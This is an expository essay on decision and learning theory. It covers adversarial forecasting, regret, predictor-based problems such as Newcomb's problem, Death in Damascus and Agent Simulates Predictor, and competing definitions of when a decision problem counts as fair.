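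Later writers usually present a simpler rule, in which it rains exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. A forecast of 40% brings rain and is off by 60 points, while a forecast of 90% brings a dry day and is off by 90. Every forecast is off by at least 50 points. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits this kind of strategy to Oakes and Dawid, but Oakes's version only sets the chance of rain, and the forecast can be much closer to that chance. For example, it answers a forecast of 51% with a 49% chance of rain.

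Under the simpler rule, whether a forecaster counts as calibrated can depend on how one groups the days. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* considers a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on odd days, which are dry, and a slightly lower chance on even days, which are wet, with the gap shrinking over time. It never rains when the forecast is exactly 50%, so the forecaster fails the strict test. But if one groups nearly equal forecasts, it rains on half of the days with a forecast of about 50%, which matches the forecast.

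Randomizing helps more here than it did in the ten-box problem. As *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) reports, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated to any desired accuracy on every sequence. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives an example of a randomized forecast in which the forecaster announces 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. An adversary who controls the weather may know these odds but must choose the weather before the draw, so it can't match the rain to the number announced. Calibration is also a weaker goal than finding the money. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how the next toss will land.

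It is hard to say how common the losing weather is. By Dawid's theorem, a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which she would be miscalibrated. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that these sequences are nevertheless typical in the topological sense, which measures the size of a set without using anyone's probabilities. Both results are correct, but the first judges rarity by the forecaster's own prior, which won't reassure anyone who doubts that prior, and the second doesn't establish how often such weather occurs.

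### How contrived the losing sequence is

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that there is a limit to how complex a world must be to defeat a particular procedure. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of binary digits and guess the next one. For each program, he builds a sequence by always writing the opposite of its guess. The program is wrong at every step, so it never learns to predict the sequence. Another program can get every digit right by generating the sequence itself.

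Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can produce the losing sequence by running the predictor's code in a short loop that flips each answer. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the loop takes 200, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. The loop is the same for every predictor, and it adds little computing time because flipping a digit is quick, so the result still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time.

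The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. A predictor that starts by guessing 0, and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, is wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if they are tied, is also wrong every time on this sequence, which someone could produce without knowing about either predictor.

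More sophisticated predictors can learn patterns like this one, but they must be more complex. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Some predictors only slightly more complex than this can do it. The bound applies to learning every such sequence, and a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For example, one that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated the beginning.

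The same count applies to the program E from earlier, which consists of its target's code and a few extra lines. So anyone who wants a procedure to handle all environments about as complex as itself can't dismiss the problem tailored to that procedure as too complicated. The problem can still be unlikely, because if the target is long, most of the environment's description is the target's code, which an environment is unlikely to contain by accident. An environment is much more likely to contain that code if the target is a published program that other people can run.

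### Regret, and what a different player would have faced

Researchers usually judge learning algorithms by regret, which compares a learner's total loss with that of a simple alternative, often repeating one action throughout. Suppose a deterministic learner chooses between left and right for T rounds. In each round, the environment runs a copy of the learner and assigns a loss of 1 to the action the copy chooses and 0 to the other.

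The learner loses 1 in every round, or T in total. Exactly one action loses 1 in each round, so the losses of "always left" and "always right" add up to T. The better of the two therefore loses at most T/2, so the learner's regret is at least T/2. If the learner goes left in 60 of 100 rounds, always going right would have lost only 40, so its regret is 60. Researchers count a learner as successful if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and every deterministic learner fails by this standard.

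A learner can escape this result by randomizing if the environment can't foresee the draw. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a bound for EXP3, a randomized algorithm. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at most about 312, while the environment can force a deterministic learner's regret to 5,000 or more.

These calculations take the charges in each round as given and ask what another action would have cost. This is reasonable if the environment always punishes one fixed learner's choices, because a different player would have faced the same charges. If the environment instead punishes whoever is playing, a player who always went right would have lost every round too. For the learner that goes left 60 times in 100 rounds, the two cases compare as follows:

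| | Environment reads this learner | Environment reads the player |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's loss | 100 | 100 |
| Loss of "always right", using the charges the learner faced | 40 | 40 |
| Loss of "always right", if it actually plays | 40 | 100 |
| Ordinary regret | 60 | 60 |
| Regret after rerunning the environment | 60 | 0 |

Arora and colleagues call the second kind of comparison policy regret. They point out that calculating ordinary regret means supposing that the adversary reacts to the player's original actions while the player takes different ones, which they say "is not a feasible situation". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts to the player.

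The adversaries in Arora and colleagues' paper react to a player's past actions and don't read anyone's code, but the two measures can still disagree. Suppose the environment charges 1 for repeating the previous round's action. Someone who always goes left loses 99 over 100 rounds. In each of the last 99 rounds, going right would have been free, so the ordinary regret is 99. But someone who always went right would also have lost 99, so the policy regret compared with constant players is zero. (A player who alternates loses nothing, but neither measure considers that player unless the comparison class includes it.)

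The disagreement can also go the other way. Arora and colleagues prove that for any player, some adversary causes policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The adversary picks an action that the player might take in the first round. If the player takes it, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do. Otherwise, they never lose anything. A deterministic player loses a total of 99 over 100 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because that measure holds the player's earlier actions fixed, so both actions lead to the same loss in each round. But its policy regret is 99, because a player who started with the other action and stuck to it would have lost nothing. This diagonal construction requires very little information about the target. Randomizing reduces the expected regret but can't eliminate it, because with two actions the player must take one of them first at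 least half the time.

Low ordinary regret can therefore be misleading. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary assigns every action a loss of 1, then keeps repeating it. Its regret stops growing because every alternative has the same loss. They also give a remedy for adversaries with limited memory. If a learner repeats each chosen action for long enough, the losses no longer depend on its earlier choices, and the average loss roughly matches that of always playing that action. With a fixed set of actions, this method keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so the average regret per round still falls towards zero.

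### Environments that simulate the learner

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and the environment responds only to its actions. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that can also run a copy of the agent and respond to what it would do in other circumstances.

In one of their examples, each room has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is a button, the agent's reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the reward is −1 if it would push and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. However, the rewards that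 agents can connect to their own actions all favour pushing. The researchers ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and all four had negative average rewards, from −0.24 to −0.50.

Such environments can distinguish between agents that would behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose two agents never take action b, and the environment simulates what each would do just after taking b. The simulated actions may differ and earn the agents different rewards, although neither agent is ever in that situation.

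A copy of an agent can predict it correctly only if the copy, given the same training, acts the same way. Alexander and colleagues show that an agent can meet this condition and still use random numbers, if all its copies read them from a shared list. The environment can then predict every random choice, so randomizing does not protect the agent.

Alexander and colleagues propose measuring self-reflection by an agent's average reward across all suitable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment that runs a copy of the player and punishes its choice has almost no influence on how this measure ranks deterministic agents, since it gives them all the same score. An environment that punishes the choices of one fixed agent can affect the ranking, because other agents may do better in it. The rewards in this second environment depend only on the player's actions,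 so it also counts in the older measure of intelligence that Alexander and colleagues adapted, which uses only ordinary environments. By Legg's argument, its weight is at least a fixed fraction of the weight the measure would give to something as complex as the agent it punishes.

### Learning in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a weaker predictor, which knows how likely an agent is to take each action but can't foresee which one it will take. They think such environments are common and give self-driving cars as an example. If other drivers learn that a type of car drives cautiously, they may cut it off more often, even on a day when it drives aggressively.

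In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death picks a city using the same probabilities as the agent. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, the expected reward is 20 × p × (1 − p). This is zero if the agent always picks the same city and is highest, at 5, when p is 0.5.

Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be at least as good as the alternatives, given that it follows that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. One common type of learner can never settle on this policy, because it almost always takes the action that currently looks best and only rarely explores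 others. Once it favours Damascus, Aleppo starts to look better, and once it favours Aleppo, Damascus does, much as happened to the CDT agent who kept changing her mind. Another type, whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, reliably settled on the best policy in an asymmetric version of the problem, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes gets a reward of 10, and an agent that always two-boxes gets 5. Whatever the agent's current policy, two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that tries both actions often enough will learn this, so the only policy it can settle on is two-boxing, and it gets 5 instead of 10.

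These learners assign values to actions while holding the policy fixed. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that assigns values to whole policies, including randomized ones, and judges each by its worst case among the environments it considers possible (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). They report that it plays optimally in Newcomb's problem and in Death in Damascus. But the agent is given all the rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn in these problems. It succeeds because it compares whole policies, not because it judges them by their worst case.

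In another of their experiments, the arm that usually gives the higher reward may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds carried this risk and a standard Bayesian learner started out 99% confident that its world was safe, the learner's median regret was about 610, compared with about 10 for the cautious agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, so the Bayesian learner's prior was correct, the cautious agent did worse, with median regret of about 40 against 0.4.

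A learner faces a further difficulty if its environment contains other learners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two agents, each with a list of policies that the other might follow. Each works out its best policy given its list, but that policy may not be on the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Solomonoff's average over computable rules is also missing from its own list, because it isn't computable. The agents can stop adding policies only if their lists already contain the best policies for agents who use those lists. Reflective oracles make such lists possible, but an ordinary program can only approximate them.

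## When a decision problem counts as fair

Simulators, proof searchers, forecasters and learners all have environments that defeat them, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can do best in every setting. Supporters of a theory can still claim that it does best in every fair problem, if they can define "fair" without checking which theory wins. Anyone who counts Newcomb's problem against CDT, but not diagonal problems against every theory, needs a definition that includes Newcomb's problem and excludes diagonal ones.

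Five problems make a convenient test:

- A bonus for not running TDT, drnickbone's example of a clearly unfair problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only for agents who don't run TDT.
- Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor reads whoever is choosing.
- Death in Damascus, in which Death also reads whoever is choosing.
- Skalse's boxes, in which the predictor reads XDT whoever is choosing.
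- Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher devised Agent Simulates Predictor, or ASP, by changing one feature of Newcomb's problem. The agent now has far more computing power than the predictor, so the predictor can't run the agent's code to the end. It can still reason about the agent in general terms, much as a teacher can be sure that a calculator will get a long sum right without doing the sum. The trouble develops in three steps:

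1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. The contents no longer seem to depend on her choice, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.
3. The predictor can't follow her simulation, but it can work out that an agent who learns the contents first will take both boxes. It leaves the opaque box empty.

She gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor, who trusts the prediction to match her choice, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

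A post by orthonormal, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), gives two formal versions, one in which the agent does well and one in which it does badly. Both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true.

In the version where the agent does well, the predictor searches all proofs in PA and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches only the proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. It looks for a proof that one of its actions would bring $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the action in the first such proof it finds. Because the agent always finishes, PA can prove what it does by tracing its run, and ZFC can prove that PA is right about this. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the prediction will match the action. The agent finds no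 proof that an action would bring $1,001,000, but finds one that taking one box would bring $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

If the proof systems are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor now always finishes, and a PA proof can trace its run to establish whether the box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both would bring $1,000, and the agent finds nothing better, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

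A commenter on the post points out that the losing agent's axioms can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right not to trust the prediction. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves it would get nothing by taking one box, and doesn't also prove that it would get $1,000,000. The proof contains no mistake, since the box really is empty, but it is empty only because the agent reasons this way.

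### Four definitions

On the simplest definition, a decision problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on the algorithms that produce them (Yudkowsky 2017, *Fair problem class*). In Yudkowsky's example of an unfair problem, an agent who chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet gets $10, while an agent who chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting money, gets nothing.

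The word "policies" covers what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret unless her victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. She never contacts a victim who would refuse, so a policy of refusing affects the outcome even though the victim never has to refuse.

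A fair problem may punish an agent for her choices but not for the method she uses to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction by arguing that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but it is much harder to maintain that she has no say in which action she takes. Gibbard and Harper, and David Lewis, had argued that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it punishes people who take both boxes, and that anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one. This won't satisfy a causal theorist, because the prediction comes before the choice.

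Under this definition, the bonus for not running TDT is unfair, while Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus are fair. Skalse's boxes are also fair, since their contents don't depend on how the person in the room thinks. ASP is unfair because two programs that both take one box can get different payoffs. A program consisting of the single instruction "take one box" gets $1,000,000, since the predictor can easily check what it will do. If a program takes one box only after a calculation too long for the predictor to establish the result, the predictor leaves the box empty and the program gets nothing.

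Any fallible predictor can treat some decision methods worse than others, and ASP is an extreme case. A predictor that is right 99% of the time treats all methods alike only if its mistakes are equally common for all of them. If it erred only on agents who deliberate slowly, they would get worse odds than quick deliberators who made the same choice. One could still class ASP as fair by counting the time an agent takes as part of its behaviour, but then it is no longer obvious where behaviour stops and method begins.

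Forbidding rewards based on an agent's decision method also leaves a loophole. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The payment would depend only on a choice, yet it would favour CDT agents about as reliably as a payment based on inspecting their code. Yudkowsky and Soares close the loophole by requiring that the outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour in the current dilemma. They also require that the agent's beliefs be accurate, so nobody can make a theory look bad by lying to its followers.

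Their definition gives the same verdicts as Yudkowsky's on the five test problems, at least if "accurate" means that the agent knows the rules. If it means that she also knows what is in the boxes, the verdicts depend on her decision theory. In the version of Skalse's boxes that targets CDT, a CDT agent can't be both certain and right about the opaque box, because she takes it if she is sure it is full and leaves it if she is sure it is empty. An FDT agent can be both certain and right in the version that targets FDT, because she foresees her own choice. The stricter reading would therefore excuse the CDT agent's loss but not the FDT agent's. It would also exclude Death in Damascus for CDT agents, who can't be both certain and right about where Death will be.

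Extensionality, which Fallenstein stated in provability logic, replaces these informal phrases with a test that someone can carry out. A problem passes if replacing one agent with another that takes the same action never changes the outcome, or never changes the odds of each outcome when the predictor makes random mistakes. The test has to apply to the rule that determines the outcome, not just to past results. If everyone who has opened the left box so far ran the same program, we can't tell from their equal winnings what a different program would get.

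Small changes in the rules can affect whether a problem is extensional. Nozick specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. Someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads then gets less than someone who takes it after reflection, so Nozick's version isn't extensional. The usual version and Death in Damascus are extensional, but the bonus and ASP are not. Skalse's boxes are also extensional, since anyone who takes a given box gets whatever is in it.

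The remaining proposal restricts what a predictor may simulate. Every simulated copy must know which problem the real agent faces, so the predictor can use only choices that the agent would make in that problem. This excludes the mind reader, who has to imagine people in Newcomb's problem when they are actually in a different one. It allows Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and ASP, as well as Skalse's boxes, because the predictor consults XDT about those same boxes. But it also allows the bonus for not running TDT, since a predictor can look for TDT in an agent's code without simulating anything. Excluding that bonus requires a further ban on rewarding agents for the decision method they use, and the two rules together exclude ASP again.

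| Problem | Method doesn't matter | Only behaviour in this problem matters | Extensional | Copies know the true problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for not running TDT | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Death in Damascus | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Skalse's boxes | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |

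None of these definitions separates Newcomb's problem from Skalse's boxes. Banning predictors that read anyone other than the person choosing would separate them, but it would also exclude many ordinary problems that depend on what somebody else decides. For example, a commuter who wants to take whichever of two roads her neighbour avoids has a reasonable problem, and she has to predict her neighbour to solve it. If they both decide by the same deterministic procedure from the same information, she will always take the same road as her neighbour, but it would be strange to call the problem unfair for that reason.

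### Skalse's defence of his boxes

Skalse expects people to call his boxes unfair, and asks which principle would exclude them. They can't say the problem is unwinnable, because an action that pays more is available to everyone, including the agent who follows XDT. They also can't say it punishes people for their theory, because someone could fill the boxes without knowing who would choose, and the winnings depend only on which box that person takes.

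A third complaint is that different people get different options. Joyce used it to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone predicted to take one box chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone predicted to take both chooses between nothing and $1,000. On this view, one-boxers leave richer because they had better options, even though they chose the worse of the two available to them. The complaint works less well against Skalse's problem, because everyone there finds the same sums in the same boxes.

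If fairness means offering everyone the same options, then Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and ASP are all unfair and Skalse's boxes are fair. This is the opposite of what a critic of CDT wants, but it doesn't entirely suit a defender of CDT either, because a CDT agent may not beat every rival even when everyone has the same options. She always looks for the act with the best effects and would beat them if she knew what those effects were, but the version of the boxes that targets CDT stops her from being both certain and right about them.

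Skalse thinks there may still be a way out, which is to deny that an XDT agent and a rival face the same problem. He distinguishes three senses in which two situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same states and actions, the same actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they decide.
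- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

The XDT agent and her rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. Their boxes look the same and have the same contents, and they read the same description. But their beliefs differ if they know which theories they follow. If XDT permits only the transparent box, the XDT agent thinks the opaque box is empty if she takes it, while her rival, who has worked out what XDT recommends, is sure it holds $2,000 whether or not he takes it. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the rival has not beaten XDT on the problem the XDT agent faced, so the counterexample fails.

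This standard has a drawback when applied to Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who knows she follows EDT can predict that she will take one box and infer that the million is probably there. A CDT agent who knows he follows CDT can predict that he will take both boxes and infer that it probably isn't. Because their epistemic states differ, they face different problems by this standard, and the EDT agent's million no longer shows that EDT did better on the same problem. Skalse recognizes that many people won't like this result, though he allows that agents who can't predict their own actions might still be comparable.

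Taken literally, epistemic equivalence would exclude far more. An EDT agent and a CDT agent deciding whether to take an umbrella also have different beliefs about which theory they follow, so they would not face the same problem either. The standard needs to cover only beliefs that bear on the payoffs, and it matters which beliefs those are.

One option is to say that two agents face the same problem when they assign the same probabilities to each outcome given each action. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT and CDT agents do, since both think that the box is 99% likely to be full given that they take one box, and 99% likely to be empty given that they take both. In Skalse's boxes, the XDT agent and the rival disagree about whether the opaque box is full given that they take it, so they face different problems. This standard separates the two cases in the way that critics of CDT want. However,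 a causal theorist has no reason to accept it, because she thinks that the relevant probability is how likely the box is to be full, and the two agents in Newcomb's problem disagree about that. The standard also excuses bad reasoning, since an agent who carelessly misjudges the odds could claim to have faced a different problem from a careful one.

Skalse considers one more reply, that XDT recommends the right choice even though the rival gets more. The rival presumably isn't making a mistake by taking the $2,000, so what is rational in the same situation would have to depend on which theory a person follows. He suspects this amounts to saying that the XDT follower and the rival face different problems after all.

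### Judging fairness over a long series

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, posted on Less Wrong, Leong (2018) pointed out that the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) may go wrong if the agent's algorithm is too complex, so the algorithm seems to matter after all. One reply was to consider a long series of such problems. Each round allows enough computing time to simulate all the earlier ones, so both the agent and the predictor know what happened in them. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will eventually learn to expect it, whatever the agent's code looks like, so in the long run only the agent's policy matters and ASP becomes fair.

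An agent can still do badly in a fair problem. Diffractor (2018) explains in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* how a standard learner based on logical induction fails here. The learner occasionally tries a random action as an experiment, which the weak predictor can't foresee. Whenever it takes both boxes as an experiment, it gets $1,000 more than it would have by taking one. It therefore takes both more and more often, the predictor starts to predict this, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round. Asymptotic decision theory avoids this by evaluating how well "always take one box" and "always take both" would each do in the whole environment, predictor included. It learns to take one box. So far the theory handles only a finite list of possible environments, and nobody has proved that it does as well as it should even on those.

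Repeating a diagonal problem many times doesn't make it unfair. In Diffractor's version of the two-box game, the prize is $1,000, and one of the boxes is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the agent. In a single round, a target who realizes she can't get the prize takes the shiny box, while a rival takes the plain one and gets the $1,000.

The target can also be a learner that plays many rounds and checks after each one what each box would have paid. Whenever it favours one box, the other starts to look better, so it settles into taking the shiny box about 50.5% of the time. Someone else who took the plain box every round would get $1,000 in 50.5% of rounds, an average of $505. Someone who always took the shiny box would get $1,000 in the other 49.5%, plus $10 every time, which also averages $505. The learner never gets the $1,000 and averages $5.05. (Diffractor's figures are slightly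 lower.) In any given round, each box pays the same to everyone who takes it, so the series is as fair as ASP by this standard.

Diffractor therefore tried a different definition. An environment is "regret-free" if the learner would not have done better by optimizing for an imaginary environment. The series with the shiny box fails this test. A learner who falsely believed that the plain box always pays best would take it every time and collect the money, because the predictor places the money based on what a learner without that belief would choose. If the predictor instead predicts the choice of whichever learner is actually choosing, the false belief doesn't help, because the predictor puts the money in the shiny box. That version is regret-free, and every theory gets either nothing or $10.

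This definition comes closer than any earlier one to separating predictors that read the player from predictors that read one fixed procedure. But Diffractor concedes that it isn't adequate. It refers to one kind of learner, so it excludes only problems in which that learner would have regrets. A diagonal problem aimed at another theory can still count as fair, and that theory will systematically do worse than the learner. The definition could refer to whichever agent is being judged, but then a simple agent could dismiss an intuitively fair game as unfair relative to itself. The proposal to compare agents' probabilities has the same flaw, since it would let careless agents excuse their own mistakes.

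### Whether the class is worth defining

Yudkowsky and Soares make their claims about fair problems conditional on someone finding a satisfactory formal definition of fairness. In the discussion Leong started, a participant called cousin_it reported defining three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. None of them covers ordinary programs or ASP, and cousin_it thought ASP didn't seem fair in spirit either, but left open whether someone could find a better class. Fallenstein's evil problems are themselves formulas in provability logic, so using provability logic doesn't remove the diagonal construction.

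Wei Dai, whose 2009 post gave rise to UDT, doubted that the search was worthwhile. For Dai, a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and ASP captures something about bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a paper by Soares and Fallenstein that describes the game Dai had in mind. The game has almost the same rules as the $10 bargaining game against the rock, but the players are a human and a UDT agent. The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she asks for $9. The agent foresees this and asks for $1, so its skill at prediction costs it money.

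Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could harm an agent. Leong thought this was part of dealing with other agents, and added that in some games a player who becomes too rational gives the others a reason to eliminate it. On this view, calling a problem unfair means that nobody should expect one theory to get the best result in all problems of that sort. An agent may still have to deal with such problems, because real situations can be unfair.

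Dai asked why anyone would want a definition that excluded ASP, when it might be possible to solve ASP without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well on ASP would mean doing worse on other problems. Dai replied that if one theory does well on problems like ASP and badly on the rest, and another does the reverse, a combined theory could identify which kind of problem it faced and apply the theory that suited it, so a theory that does well on both kinds ought to exist.

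The argument has some force for ASP, although the predictor would also have to foresee what the combined theory would do. It doesn't work for diagonal problems, because a predictor can build a new one around the combined theory, just as it could around each patched version of XDT. Anyone who wants to call a theory the best therefore has to restrict the problems in some way.

Dai preferred to consider only the problems that people and their AI systems will actually face, and to judge a theory by how well it trades them off against one another. This approach requires no definition of fairness, but it does require some idea of how common each problem will be, since a diagonal problem would be weighted by its frequency. Leong separated the theoretical project from the practical one of building algorithms that cope with unfairness, and defended the theoretical project on the grounds that one class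 of fair problems had led to CDT and another to TDT.

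## Which losses are a fault in the procedure

Calling a problem fair doesn't settle whether an agent who does badly in it made a mistake. People lose fair bets that they were right to take. To show a mistake, a critic has to compare what the agent got with something it could have got, and there are at least four benchmarks to choose from:

1. The most that any agent at all could get in the problem.
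2. What a particular rival gets.
3. What this agent would have got if its procedure had given a different answer.
4. What this agent would have got by declining to play.

The four disagree about Skalse's boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 unless the target theory permits taking it. Suppose the target is a procedure that selects one box, the rival takes the other, and anyone may take neither box.

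| | Target takes the transparent box | Target takes the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| What the target gets | $1,000 | $0 |
| Most that any agent could get | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| What the rival gets | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| The target's result if its procedure had picked the other box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Declining to play | $0 | $0 |

A target falls $1,000 short of its rival whichever box it takes, but by the third benchmark only taking the opaque box is a mistake. A target that takes the transparent box did as well as it could, because choosing the opaque box would have emptied it. So a CDT agent who starts out 70% confident that the opaque box is full, and takes it, makes a mistake that a CDT agent who starts out 30% confident avoids by taking the transparent box.

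The first benchmark is too strict to use alone, because every deterministic procedure falls short of it somewhere and would count as faulty. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* defines rationality as winning and accepts a similar conclusion, that no agent is rational in every problem. But a criticism that applies to every possible procedure gives nobody a reason to switch from one to another.

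The second benchmark depends on which rival the target is compared with. If the target takes the transparent box, a rival that always takes it also gets $1,000, so that comparison gives no reason to fault the target. A critic who picks the rival that happens to win needs a reason to think the target should have acted like that rival.

The third benchmark is the most disputed because it raises the old argument about Newcomb's problem. The benchmark lets the prediction change along with the answer, whereas a causal theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed and says that the agent who took the transparent box gave up $1,000.

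The third benchmark makes the most practical sense for someone writing a program who knows that the predictor will run whichever version she finishes. She can write one that takes the transparent box and earns $1,000 or one that takes the opaque box and earns nothing, but no deterministic version earns $2,000.

### Whether the rival was lucky

One excuse for the target is that its rival was lucky. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1,000,000. It is worth $1 on average, so someone who cares only about the money shouldn't buy it, and winning doesn't change that. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* objects that if doing better in a given case made an agent more rational, it would be rational to buy whichever ticket happened to win.

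Skalse replies that the principle doesn't apply directly to his boxes. A lottery buyer's information doesn't determine which ticket will win, but the XDT agent's information logically entails what is in the opaque box, because she knows the rule for filling it and the theory that the rule mentions.

This reply is strong against EDT and FDT agents who foresee their own choice, since they know they are leaving $2,000 behind. The CDT agent has a better excuse of ignorance. Her information also entails the contents, but she would have to know her own choice before she could work out the contents from it.

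Whether the rival was lucky depends on how it chose. A program that always takes the opaque box, without reading anything, is like someone with a winning lottery ticket, because it would have taken the box even if it had been empty. A rival that first works out what XDT recommends is more like someone who buys a ticket after seeing the draw. The lottery argument therefore works only against the simplest rivals, which choose without calculating.

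A different excuse for a loss is that nobody could have chosen to be the rival. Another commenter makes this argument about a natural rock that gets $9 from an LDT agent. A designer who built an AI to behave like the rock would average slightly less than $5, the commenter says, because the LDT opponent would recognize the plan. On this view, LDT does no worse than any other agent the designer could have picked.

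That is a reasonable defence against an opponent who responds to a player's reasons for making a demand, but Skalse's predictor responds only to XDT. A designer who installs the rule "take the opaque box" collects $2,000, whatever her motives, if the predictor has already targeted XDT, but nothing if it will target whichever procedure she installs. So she should regret installing XDT only if the predictor would have kept targeting XDT after she replaced it.

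### Whether the target chose rightly anyway

Someone might grant that the rival's win was no accident and still argue from the third benchmark that the target chose rightly. Skalse thinks one could reasonably hold this view, because XDT's followers do better if it recommends the transparent box than if it recommends the opaque one.

But the rival also seems right to take the $2,000, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and doesn't try to explain it in detail.

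Giving two people different advice about the same boxes is less peculiar under FDT than under CDT. For an FDT agent, the contents of the opaque box depend on her answer if the predictor has run her decision function, but not if it has run somebody else's. The same rule therefore gives different advice to someone whose decision function was run and someone whose wasn't, much as "avoid what makes you ill" gives different advice to people with different allergies. A causal theorist will reject the comparison because peanuts affect people differently, whereas the opaque box would pay $2,000 to anyone who took it.

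The defence also fits poorly with a human who follows a theory by choice. Suppose she has always done what XDT recommends, and the predictor has examined only the theory, not her. If she abandons XDT at the last moment and takes the opaque box, she gets $2,000. XDT's recommendation may have been the best one it could make, but she had no reason to obey it. A program can't abandon its procedure like this, because whatever it does is what its code does. A program that follows XDT everywhere except here is a different procedure, and the predictor in this problem doesn't examine it.

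So "the target chose rightly" can mean that no other answer from the procedure would have been better, which is true of a target that takes the transparent box. It can also mean that the person in the room had no better act available, which is false if she was free to depart from the procedure.

### Telling the target what the rival chose

Paul Christiano defended the target in another way when Fallenstein presented the evil problems. He wasn't surprised that a rival does better if it runs the target and so thinks for longer. He proposed a weaker standard than beating every rival, which was that the target should do at least as well as the rival once it is told what the rival chooses. He needed some allowance for thinking time anyway, since nobody would expect UDT with ten years to think to match CDT with eleven. He thought UDT should meet the standard in every extensional problem, and that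 it was essentially the only theory that would.

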